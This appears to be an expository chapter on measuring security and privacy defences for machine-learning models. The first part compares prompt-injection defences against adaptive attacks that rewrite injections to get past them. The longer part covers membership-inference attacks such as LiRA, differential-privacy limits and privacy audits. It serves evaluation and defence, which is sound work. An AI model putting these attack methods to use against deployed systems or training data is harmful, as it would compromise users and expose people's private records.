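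Two curves are comparable only if the attackers had the same knowledge, access and number of attempts. Knowing how MELON worked raised the attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%, enough to reverse many comparisons. Test conditions that seem minor also matter. Russinovich found that attacks on an undefended model succeeded in 36.1% of 172 cases when he limited each turn to 768 tokens, and in 46.5% when he allowed 4,096. The shorter limit cut off some replies before the model had finished complying with the attacker's request.

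An untuned baseline makes a new defence look better than it is. Designers spend more time adjusting their own defence than the ones they compare it with. While developing CounterSteer for gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich tried at least 16 strengths and at least 20 variants. His chart for that model plots each defence as a single point. The filter PIGuard let 1.1% of attacks succeed but kept 58.2% of the undefended model's utility. A looser threshold might have made PIGuard compare much better, but a single point can't show whether it would.

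Trying many settings also makes it easy to pick one that was just lucky. If 20 settings all had a true attack success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tested each on a separate set of 100 attacks, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 5%. Evaluators therefore choose a setting on development data, then measure it once on separate test data.

In Russinovich's own work, for example, a variant of CounterSteer beat the version he eventually kept in every comparison on the development data. In one comparison, 6.3% of attacks succeeded against the variant and 12.6% against the other version. On the test data for the same kind of attack, 4 of 24 attacks succeeded against the variant and 1 against the other version. He rejected the variant. A difference of three attacks is weak evidence that the variant was worse, but its lead on the development data clearly did not carry over to the test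 data.

Some researchers reduce a whole curve to one number, such as the area under it. This averages attack success over a range of utility, including levels at which nobody would run the system. In another invented example, defence C has 5% attack success at every utility up to 60% and 50% above that, while defence D has 20% up to 60% and 30% above. The average from zero to 100% utility is 23% for C and 24% for D, so C looks slightly better. But a company that needs its assistant to complete at least 80% of tasks would face 50% attack success with C and 30% with D.

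Real curves have unusable regions as well. On the model Qwen3-30B, Russinovich's two highest strengths for CounterSteer cut attack success to 3.3% and about 1.1%, but they also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 19.6 and 39.3 percentage points, so he chose a lower strength. An area under the curve that included the two highest would credit CounterSteer with results he had decided weren't worth the drop in completed tasks.

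### When a better attack appears

A better attack may raise one defence's curve much more than another's, and then the frontier changes too.

In a test of 180 fixed attack cases with Qwen3-30B, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time against PIGuard, which kept 62.7% of the undefended model's utility. They succeeded 7.2% of the time against CounterSteer, which kept 94.1%, so neither defence dominated the other. Russinovich then used AutoDojo, a program that repeatedly rewrites attacks against the live system. Attack success rose to 36.0% against PIGuard and 18.8% against CounterSteer. Because CounterSteer also kept more utility, it dominated PIGuard on these measurements.

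The rewriting explains very little of PIGuard's result, because AutoDojo's four starting texts alone reached 33.2%. The two tests used different attack wordings and different cases, and PIGuard did much worse on the second set. On gpt-oss-20b, PIGuard (16.6%) and CounterSteer (17.5%) were almost level under AutoDojo. Russinovich designed CounterSteer, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

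When someone publishes a stronger attack, evaluators need to run it against every defence in the comparison and redraw all the curves. If they redraw the curve for only one defence, it may look worse than the others simply because they tested it against a stronger attack.

### Comparing at matched utility

A common shortcut is to compare attack success at the same level of utility. A defence then can't look better just by refusing more requests, and evaluators don't have to decide how to weigh successful attacks against lost utility. This is much fairer than comparing A's strictest setting, which has 70% utility, with B's loosest, which has 90%.

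Which defence is better can depend heavily on the level of utility required. In the first invented example, suppose a company uses only single settings. If it requires at least 80% utility, B is better, with attack success of 20% compared with A's 30%. At 85%, A is better, with 30% compared with B's 35%. At 90%, B is better again, with 50% compared with A's 60%, and at 95% only A qualifies. Provost and Fawcett give a similar example in which three classifiers are each best under a different limit on false alarms. A designer who reports only one level can choose the one that favours their own defence, so the comparison should cover every level that users might plausibly need.

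Matching also depends on how the evaluator scores utility. With CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b kept 85.2% of its undefended utility under the original scoring. Much of the apparent loss came from unusual spaces and dashes that the scoring software didn't recognise. When Russinovich treated them as ordinary ones, the figure rose to 94.4%. If a comparison required 90% utility, the defence would qualify only with the corrected scoring.

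Two defences can also score about the same on one measure of utility while damaging the output to very different degrees. In Hermon and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, fidelity was 75.3% with ASIDE, which changes how the model represents untrusted text, and 73.9% with SecAlign. But the model correctly processed the planted text as data in 39.6% of examples with ASIDE and 67.0% with SecAlign. More than a third of the outputs with ASIDE matched neither the answer that included the planted text nor the one that left it out.

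## How to measure what a model leaks about its training data

An attacker who guesses whether a record was in a model's training data can miss a member (a record that was in the data) or mistake a non-member for one. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these errors, so evaluators report two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members.

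### Testing one record

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set up the measurement as a game. The evaluator trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and has to say which kind of record it is. This is a hypothesis test, with "the record was not in the training data" as the null hypothesis.

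The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, which is low when the model is confident of the correct label. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker calls every record with a loss below some threshold a member. But some records are much easier than others, and almost any model will confidently label a clear photo of a horse, even one that never saw that photo in training.

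The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, from the same paper, allows for this by asking how models behave on this particular record with and without it in their training data:

1. The attacker trains many imitation models, known as shadow models, on similar data. Half of them train on the record and half don't.
2. The attacker takes each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to a score, log(p / (1 − p)).
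3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores of those that didn't.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. The result is the likelihood ratio.
5. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker says "member".

Suppose that scores for one patient's record average 4 when a shadow model trained on it and 1 when it didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model is 99% confident on this record, which is a score of 4.6. That score is about 540 times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it wasn't. For an easier record, the averages might be 4.8 and 4.5. The same 99% confidence then gives a ratio of about 1, which is almost no evidence either way. The simple loss attack would treat the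 two records identically because the model is equally confident on both.

Step 2 converts the confidences because raw values bunch up near 0 and 1, where a bell curve fits badly. The bell curves let the attacker estimate how often very rare events happen using only a few models. Counting them directly wouldn't work, because 128 scores from models not trained on the record are too few to measure something that happens once in 1,000 cases.

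Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, at an FPR of 0.1%. The simple loss attack had a TPR of 0.0%. Comparing each record with its own shadow models raised this to 1.7%, and adding the converted scores and bell curves raised it to 5.6%. The TPR reached 8.4% when the attacker also queried flipped and shifted copies of each photo. A version that takes less computation, using only models that never saw the record, reached 7.1%.

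The attack used 256 shadow models, each trained on a random half of the photos, so that the same models could be used to test every record. Each took about six minutes to train, or roughly 26 hours for all 256 in sequence. The attacker doesn't need to copy the target's design exactly. Against one network, using shadow models of a related design lowered the true positive rate only from 5% to 4%.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only estimates that ratio, and it uses a single score instead of the whole model, so its results are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

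### The ROC curve

A lower threshold catches more members but also more non-members. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve shows the TPR on the vertical axis and the FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold the attacker could choose. For the invented patient's record, four points on the curve are:

| Score needed to say "member" | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 99.9% |
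| 2.3 | 10% | 95.7% |
| 3.3 | 1% | 75.0% |
| 4.1 | 0.1% | 46.4% |

Random guessing gives a diagonal line on which the two rates are equal.

An ROC curve is easy to confuse with a trade-off curve. Each point on a trade-off curve is a strength of defence the company can choose, while each point on an ROC curve is a threshold the attacker can choose against a fixed defence. Neither axis of an ROC curve measures utility, so to put a privacy defence on a trade-off chart, the evaluator takes one number from its ROC curve, such as the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, and plots it against the model's accuracy. Each strength of the defence has its own ROC curve and contributes one point to the chart.

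### Why average accuracy misleads

Early studies usually reported accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where random guessing scores 50%. Carlini and colleagues show the problem with this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks on 100,000 people. The first is always right about a known group of 100 and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first exposes about 50 members with certainty, while the second reveals almost nothing about anyone.

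Real attacks show the same problem. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 model that trained on 25,000 photos, with another 25,000 as non-members.

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Older attack that targets only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The third attack has the lowest accuracy but identifies about 550 members with 25 false positives. LiRA identifies about 2,100 with the same number of false positives. The loss attack is accurate mainly because it correctly identifies non-members. It was right about all of the 1% of photos with the highest loss, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, which it rates as the most likely members.

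The area under the ROC curve, another common summary, has a similar weakness. It averages over every FPR, including those above 50%, where an accusation is nearly worthless.

Even an FPR of 0.1% may be too high if members are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people were in a medical study. At LiRA's rates, the attacker would correctly identify 84 of them and wrongly flag 99 other people, so fewer than half of those flagged would have been in the study.

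Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that most tests of LiRA overstate how well the attack works. Evaluators often attack models that are overconfident about their training data, and they choose the threshold using the true membership labels, which an outsider doesn't have. When Jebreel and colleagues used standard methods to reduce overconfidence, LiRA became much weaker and the models became more accurate. When they set the threshold from shadow models alone and assumed that at most 10% of records were members, the share of flagged records that were actually members often fell well below its earlier near-perfect level.

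This matters a lot for predicting what an outsider could do, but less to a company testing its own model, which knows which records it trained on and usually wants to measure the worst case. But Jebreel and colleagues also found that retraining the model changed which records LiRA flagged at very low FPRs, although the ranking of records was more stable. A company therefore can't rely on one run to find the few records it should remove.

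A small gap between training and test accuracy is not good evidence of privacy either. Carlini and colleagues found that one model was 100 times as vulnerable as another with an identical gap. Jebreel and colleagues report that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success, so it may be a useful warning sign that can be measured without running an attack.

### The limit set by differential privacy

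Differential privacy limits both error rates for every possible attack. It is a property of the training program, which has to use randomness, and not of one finished model. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set of outputs E and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. With a small ε and δ, any result is almost as likely without that person's record as with it.

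The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the record and D′ not contain it, and let E be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to say "member". Then P[M(D) ∈ E] is the TPR and P[M(D′) ∈ E] is the FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also covers the complementary event, in which the attacker says "non-member". This has probability 1 − FPR without the record and 1 − TPR with it. Since the definition holds with the datasets in either order,

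1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ,

which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

The lower of the two limits applies. The table shows it for a δ close to zero.

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the first limit is 298% and rules nothing out. The second allows an attacker to identify almost every member. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes these four values of ε for comparing private image classifiers because they cover the range researchers usually consider. The guarantees at the two ends of that range are very different.

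The limits are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall far short of them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that an attacker reaches them only if the program uses its whole privacy budget to reveal that one person's information.

The value of δ has to be very small. A program that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it always exposes somebody. Researchers therefore usually set δ well below 1/n.

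Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, point out that differential privacy limits the two rates for each record, calculated over the randomness of training. Most LiRA results instead average the rates over many records. LiRA's 8.4% is one such average, so the most exposed records may be at far greater risk.

### Describing privacy by the whole error curve

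One pair of ε and δ can describe a program's privacy rather poorly. Dong and colleagues replace it with a trade-off function, which gives the attacker's lowest possible rate of missed members for each FPR. If α is the FPR,

T(α) = lowest value of 1 − TPR among all attacks with an FPR of at most α.

Despite its name, the function has nothing to do with utility. It is the ROC curve of the best possible attack turned upside down, so a higher curve means more privacy. With perfect privacy, T(α) = 1 − α, which is random guessing. A program is f-differentially private if its trade-off function is never below a chosen curve f, for any pair of datasets that differ in one record. The two limits derived above are the special case

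f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

Another useful curve describes programs that add normally distributed noise to a result. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1/μ times the most that one person's record can change the result, telling whether the record is present is at most as easy as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private. At an FPR of 0.1%, the highest TPR is about 0.5%, 1.8% and 46% respectively. (The invented patient's two curves were 3 standard deviations apart, hence the 46.4% in the earlier table.)

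The whole curve can give a much tighter limit than one pair of ε and δ. A program with μ = 1 satisfies the standard definition with δ = 0.00001 and ε of about 4.4. Someone who knew only that pair would calculate that the TPR could reach about 8% at an FPR of 0.1%, which is more than four times the real maximum.

The curve also shows how protection weakens for people with several records. For a person with k records, μ becomes kμ. If a dataset is protected at μ = 1, a patient with three scans in it is protected at μ = 3, and the highest TPR an attack can reach rises from 1.8% to 46%.

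### Using an attack to check a privacy claim

The first limit also works in reverse. If an attack on one record has a known TPR and FPR, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

With a TPR of 5%, an FPR of 0.1% and a δ close to zero, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, so a developer who claimed ε = 1 for that program would be wrong. Evaluators call this test a privacy audit. It gives a lower limit on ε and the proof gives an upper limit, so the true value should lie between them.

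The auditor only estimates the two rates, so the 3.9 needs a correction for chance. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack produces 50 true positives and 1 false positive. The measured TPR is 5% and the measured FPR is 0.1%. But with 95% confidence, the true TPR is above about 3.7% and the true FPR is below about 0.56%, so ε is at least 1.9. With 100,000 models on each side and the same measured rates, the lower bound on ε would be about 3.7.

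### An audit that refuted a claim

In 2022 a training method called backpropagation clipping appeared to be a major advance. Its designers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a 30-fold improvement on the previous state of the art.

Tramèr and colleagues audited the designers' published code. They took a digit from the test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a small checkerboard in one corner. A model would be unlikely to give the picture that label unless it had trained on the picture. They tried 25 digits, kept the one that leaked most and used further models to choose a loss threshold. To keep the statistics valid, they discarded these models before the real test.

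They then trained 100,000 models on the ordinary digits and 100,000 on the same digits plus the altered one. The attack classified the altered picture as training data for 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the models that weren't. With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 true positives. After a very cautious correction for chance, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

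The fault was in the code. Standard private training, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the model, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. The new method did the same at each layer of the network. Its code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's signal was already divided by 4,096 when the code applied the limit. The code then also divided the limit by 4,096 to set the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The designers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

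So the apparent advance came at least partly from a lack of protection. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar earlier mistakes. They estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

### When an audit finds nothing

Like any failed attack, an audit that finds no violation doesn't confirm the guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that modern privacy software is hard to audit from its inputs and outputs alone because one program can chain together many different components. It proposes tests that also examine the program's internals during development.

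The computation required is another obstacle, since nobody can train a large language model thousands of times. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies audits in which the model is trained once and an auditor guesses which of many known records were in its training data. These audits need far less computation, but for some algorithms the lower limit they give for ε seems to stay below the true value even with a very large number of guesses.

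For DP-SGD, the gap between proofs and audits is fairly small. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits found lower limits within about 30% of the proven upper limit under several threat models. A developer with a proven ε of 8 therefore shouldn't assume the true value is much smaller.

Modi and colleagues then added a filter that removes suspicious-looking records during training. The proven ε stayed the same, but existing audits that plant an unusual record now gave a lower limit close to zero. They acknowledge that the filter may make the program more private, or may only remove the kind of record these audits rely on. The filter still improved the lower limit when they planted records designed to get past it, but an attacker might find better ones.

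## Privacy defences: what measurement showed about leakage and accuracy

Developers can protect training data with DP-SGD, which has a proven privacy guarantee, or with a heuristic defence, which is supported only by test results. Heuristic defences have often failed to stop attacks in tests. DP-SGD makes models too inaccurate to use on some data, but this is much less true on other data. Most papers that introduce a heuristic defence claim that it offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD, but these results weaken the assumptions behind that claim.

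### Early defences and simple attacks

In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) retested two defences whose designers had reported attack accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing.

The first defence, adversarial regularisation, trains the classifier against an attack model. At each step, the attack model learns to tell training records from other records using the classifier's outputs. The classifier then learns to give correct labels while reducing the attack model's accuracy. The second defence, MemGuard, adds noise to the classifier's confidence scores without changing the classifier. It chooses the noise so that an attack model rates every record as exactly 50% likely to be a training record, and so that the highest-scoring label stays the same.

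The designers of both defences had tested them only against neural networks trained to recognise members. Song and Mittal tried simpler attacks. One predicts "member" whenever the classifier gives the right label. Others compare the classifier's confidence or uncertainty with a threshold, which the attacker sets separately for each label.

| Defence | Dataset | Attack accuracy, designers' test | Attack accuracy, simpler attacks |
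|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularisation | Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard | Location30 | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard | Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% |

Adversarial regularisation protected records no better than early stopping, which means ending training before the model fits its training data too closely. Any developer can stop training early without adding a special defence.

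MemGuard's designers had not considered an attacker who knows about the defence. MemGuard also never changes the classifier's predicted label, so it can't affect an attack that only checks whether that label is right. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all its training records and 60% of other records. An attacker who guesses that a record was used in training whenever the classifier labels it correctly will be right about all the training records and 40% of the others, which is 70% accuracy on an equal mix.

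### Attacks that use only the label

MemGuard uses confidence masking, which disguises the scores that an attack relies on but doesn't change what the model has memorised from its training data. According to Aerni and colleagues, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) showed that such defences fail against an attacker who uses only the final label.

Confidence masking nevertheless reappeared in HAMP, a defence published in 2024. HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the labels in the same order. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which uses those scores, identified only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

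Aerni and colleagues then tried a simple label-only attack. They made 18 versions of each photo by flipping it and shifting it by up to four pixels, and recorded which versions the model labelled correctly. A model often labels more versions correctly if it trained on the original. The attacker uses shadow models to learn which patterns of right and wrong answers suggest membership. This attack identified almost three times as many members as LiRA. As with gradient masking in image classifiers, the defence had mostly hidden the signal the standard attack used.

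### A defence that exposes one person

All these rates are averages over many records. To show what an average can hide, Aerni and colleagues designed a deliberately bad defence called "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't.

That person has no privacy. But if there are 25,000 members, an attacker who uses the output identifies only one of them, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.004%. Doubling the number of members would halve the measured leakage without helping the exposed person. Differential privacy does account for this exposure. The output 1 is certain with the person's record and impossible without it, so the definition holds only if δ = 1, which guarantees no privacy.

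Real models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photos. LiRA's TPR, measured in the usual way across all the photos, was about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%.

They then calculated both rates for each photo separately, setting each photo's threshold so that the attack wrongly classified the photo as a member for at most 0.1% of the models that hadn't trained on it. For the most exposed photo, the TPR was 99.9%. The 4% would be very misleading to a patient whose record was as unusual as that photo.

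The most exposed photos were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. A model can't easily infer such a photo's given label from other photos, so it can match that label only by memorising it.

### Planting records that are easy to expose

Few researchers can train 20,000 models to test one defence. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 canaries, records chosen to be about as vulnerable as the worst real ones. They trained 64 models, with each canary in a random half of them, and attacked each model using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

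The choice of canaries largely determines the result. For the undefended models, 500 random photos would give a TPR of about 4%. The single most exposed photo gave 99.9%, but the 500 most exposed real photos gave 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. Photos with random wrong labels came close to 99.9%.

Each canary also has to be unusual in a different way. If an evaluator planted 500 photos of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and none of the photos would be unusual any more. Random wrong labels avoid this because they have no pattern for the model to learn.

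### Five defences retested

Aerni and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10, all with at least 88% accuracy on new photos. One was HAMP. The others work as follows:

- RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too low. Whenever the loss drops below a set level, the next training step raises it again.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to copy their answers, but for each record it copies only models that did not train on that record.
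- Data-free distillation trains an ordinary model, uses it to guide the creation of synthetic images, and trains a second model on those images alone.
- Self-supervised learning first learns useful features from photos without labels, then adds a simple classifier. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

Mislabelled canaries worked well for testing HAMP, RelaxLoss and distillation, but were useless for testing self-supervised learning, which learns mostly without labels. The finished models gave the planted wrong label for only 1.3% of the mislabelled photos they had trained on. The researchers therefore planted photos from ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection.

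Self-supervised training teaches the model to represent altered versions of the same photo in similar ways, so they also changed the attack to measure how similar those representations were. Against MoCo, this raised the TPR on ordinary photos from 2.0% to 23.6%, even before they planted any canaries.

SELENA came with a proof that its 25 models reveal nothing about whether a record was in the training data when they are queried on that record alone. The proof does not cover leakage through similar records. Suppose the data contain a photo of a bird mislabelled "airplane" and a near-duplicate with the correct label. Models trained on the mislabelled photo may answer "airplane" for both, and the final model may learn the wrong label by copying their answer for the near-duplicate.

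The TPR for mislabelled canaries was 13.8% without near-duplicates and 52.7% with them. Each near-duplicate was in the training data only half the time, so near-duplicates could expose only about half the canaries. When copies of the mislabelled photos were always present, the TPR rose to 99.7%. SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found near-duplicates with different labels in CIFAR-10 itself. They found no natural pairs in which both labels were wrong, as they were in the 99.7% test.

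The table compares LiRA on ordinary photos with the adapted attack on canaries. Both columns give the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Ordinary photos, LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
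| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

(The undefended 13.4% differs from the earlier 4% because the two tests used different models.)

Data-free distillation looked the most private in the ordinary test but was second worst in the canary test. Some researchers had argued that it protects privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the training photos. Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested the method with membership inference.

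The order in the last column is uncertain. The attacks on self-supervised learning assume the attacker can read the model's internal features, while the others need only its outputs. HAMP's lead may also shrink. When the researchers removed HAMP's disguise from the confidence scores, LiRA did more than twice as well as the label-only attack, so a better label-only attack could probably expose many more canaries.

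The test also favours the attacker, who knows almost all of the training data. An outsider would probably do worse, as Jebreel and colleagues argued about LiRA's earlier results. But Aerni and colleagues found that this knowledge had a negligible effect compared with changing the attack or the canaries.

### DP-SGD at the same accuracy

None of the original evaluations of these defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Designers usually ran DP-SGD with enough noise for a moderately strong guarantee, often with ε between 4 and 8, and then reported that their own defence was more accurate.

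Aerni and colleagues consider it unfair to compare heuristic defences, which have no privacy guarantee, with DP-SGD tuned to provide one. They reduced the noise in DP-SGD until its accuracy was similar to that of the other defences, which removed any useful guarantee. They then tested it with three kinds of canary and reported the highest true positive rate (TPR) of the three.

| DP-SGD setting | Model accuracy | Proven ε | TPR on canaries |
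|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy | 88.3% | About 3,600 | 2.7% |
| High accuracy | 91.1% | About 180 million | 9.5% |
| Very high accuracy | 91.8% | About 1.1 billion | 63.2% |

The proof rules out essentially nothing at any of these values of ε. Even so, the medium setting exposed about a tenth as many canaries as HAMP and was slightly more accurate. The high setting was more accurate and exposed fewer canaries than HAMP, RelaxLoss and both self-supervised versions.

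Aerni and colleagues also report that heuristic defences with accuracy similar to DP-SGD's high setting leaked at least 5.5 times as much. That ratio comes from SELENA, whose accuracy was almost 2 percentage points higher, so the two are only roughly matched. SELENA remains on the frontier and dominates DP-SGD's very high setting, with higher accuracy and fewer exposed canaries. But both exposed more than half of the canaries, and the researchers consider neither suitable for critical uses.

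They suspect that no defence can do much better at that level of accuracy without extra data. Vitaly Feldman has proved that when a dataset contains many rare cases, a model may have to memorise some labels to be as accurate as possible on new examples. If that applies here, the last percentage point or two of accuracy comes partly from memorising the most exposed records.

The comparison covers only CIFAR-10. The DP-SGD rates are lower bounds, although the researchers knew of no attack that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. They ran SELENA only at its designers' settings, and a different setting might offer a better trade-off. The study is good evidence that anyone proposing a heuristic defence should compare it with DP-SGD at similar accuracy, but weaker evidence that DP-SGD would outperform such defences on other data.

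### How DP-SGD limits each record's influence

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that record. It then moves the parameters a small step in the average direction. DP-SGD makes two changes:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/B) · ( Σ clip(g_i) + σC · ξ ),

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

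Here w_t is the list of parameters after t steps, η is the step size, B is the number of records in the batch and g_i is the gradient for record i. C is the maximum gradient length, σ is the noise multiplier, and ξ is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to a fifth of its size and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged, so no record can change the sum by more than 1. The noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. A mislabelled photo tends to produce a long gradient because the model keeps getting it wrong, so clipping limits the influence of the records that would otherwise be easiest to expose.

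A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε from the noise multiplier, the share of the data in each batch and the number of training steps. To train for more steps at the same ε, a developer has to add more noise at each step.

The noise reduces accuracy because it affects every parameter. Suppose a model with a million parameters is trained with σ = 1, C = 1 and batches of 256 records. The noise then has a length of about √1,000,000 / 256 = 3.9, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1, so most of each step is random. With a batch of 16,384 records, the noise's length falls to about 0.06. A larger batch also uses more of the data at every step, so keeping the same ε requires a higher σ or fewer steps, but accuracy is often still better.

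Many researchers concluded from this sort of arithmetic that large networks were unsuited to DP-SGD.

### Higher accuracy with the same guarantee

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) trained a small classifier on fixed, hand-designed image features, which left less for private training to learn. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy was 60.3% at ε = 1 and 69.3% at ε = 3. The features also limited accuracy, since the same model reached only about 71% without privacy.

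De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, went back to large standard networks. Their starting version was 50.8% accurate at ε = 8, measured on photos they had set aside for tuning. They then made five changes, one after another:

| Change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rescale the network's internal signals within each image | 66.3% |
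| Increase the batch from 256 to 4,096 photos | 70.0% |
| Standardise the network's weights | 71.2% |
| Use 16 altered copies of each photo | 78.4% |
| Average the parameters over the course of training | 79.7% |

None of these changes weakens the privacy guarantee. For example, DP-SGD averages the gradients of each photo's 16 copies before clipping, so each photo still contributes at most C. Clipping each copy separately would have made the guarantee much weaker.

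With an even larger batch and more copies, De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on the official test photos at ε = 8, up from the previous best of 71.7% at ε = 7.5. Better training therefore recovered much of the accuracy loss that researchers had blamed on differential privacy. The same type of network still exceeds 95% when trained without differential privacy.

The table shows results at four values of ε, next to the highest TPR that each guarantee allows at an FPR of 0.1%. For the last column, the model was pretrained on ImageNet without differential privacy, then trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD.

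| ε | Highest TPR the proof allows | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Accuracy, ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Without other data, accuracy is highest at the value of ε where the proof guarantees almost no protection against this attack. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, Tramèr and Boneh's smaller model was still more accurate. De and colleagues also did not count the privacy lost through tuning. Each trial run on private data can reveal a little about that data, so a developer who repeated their search on patient records would have a higher ε than the table lists.

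Results on ImageNet itself, which has over a million training photos, depend even more on data from outside the dataset. Training only on ImageNet gave 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 6.9% at ε = 13.2 in earlier work. Starting from a network already trained on an internal collection of 4 billion images gave 86.7% at ε = 8. The same starting network reached 88.5% without privacy, so DP-SGD lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points here.

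### Whether public data solves the problem

The guarantee in the last column covers only the CIFAR-10 photos, not the data used for the first stage, so developers have to start with data that need no protection.

Mokhtari and colleagues recount a further objection by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist mainly of photos of everyday objects, so training on one is excellent preparation for the other. Hospital scans look nothing like those photos and may be rare in public collections. Legal or ethical rules may also prevent a hospital from using a large, unchecked collection from the internet.

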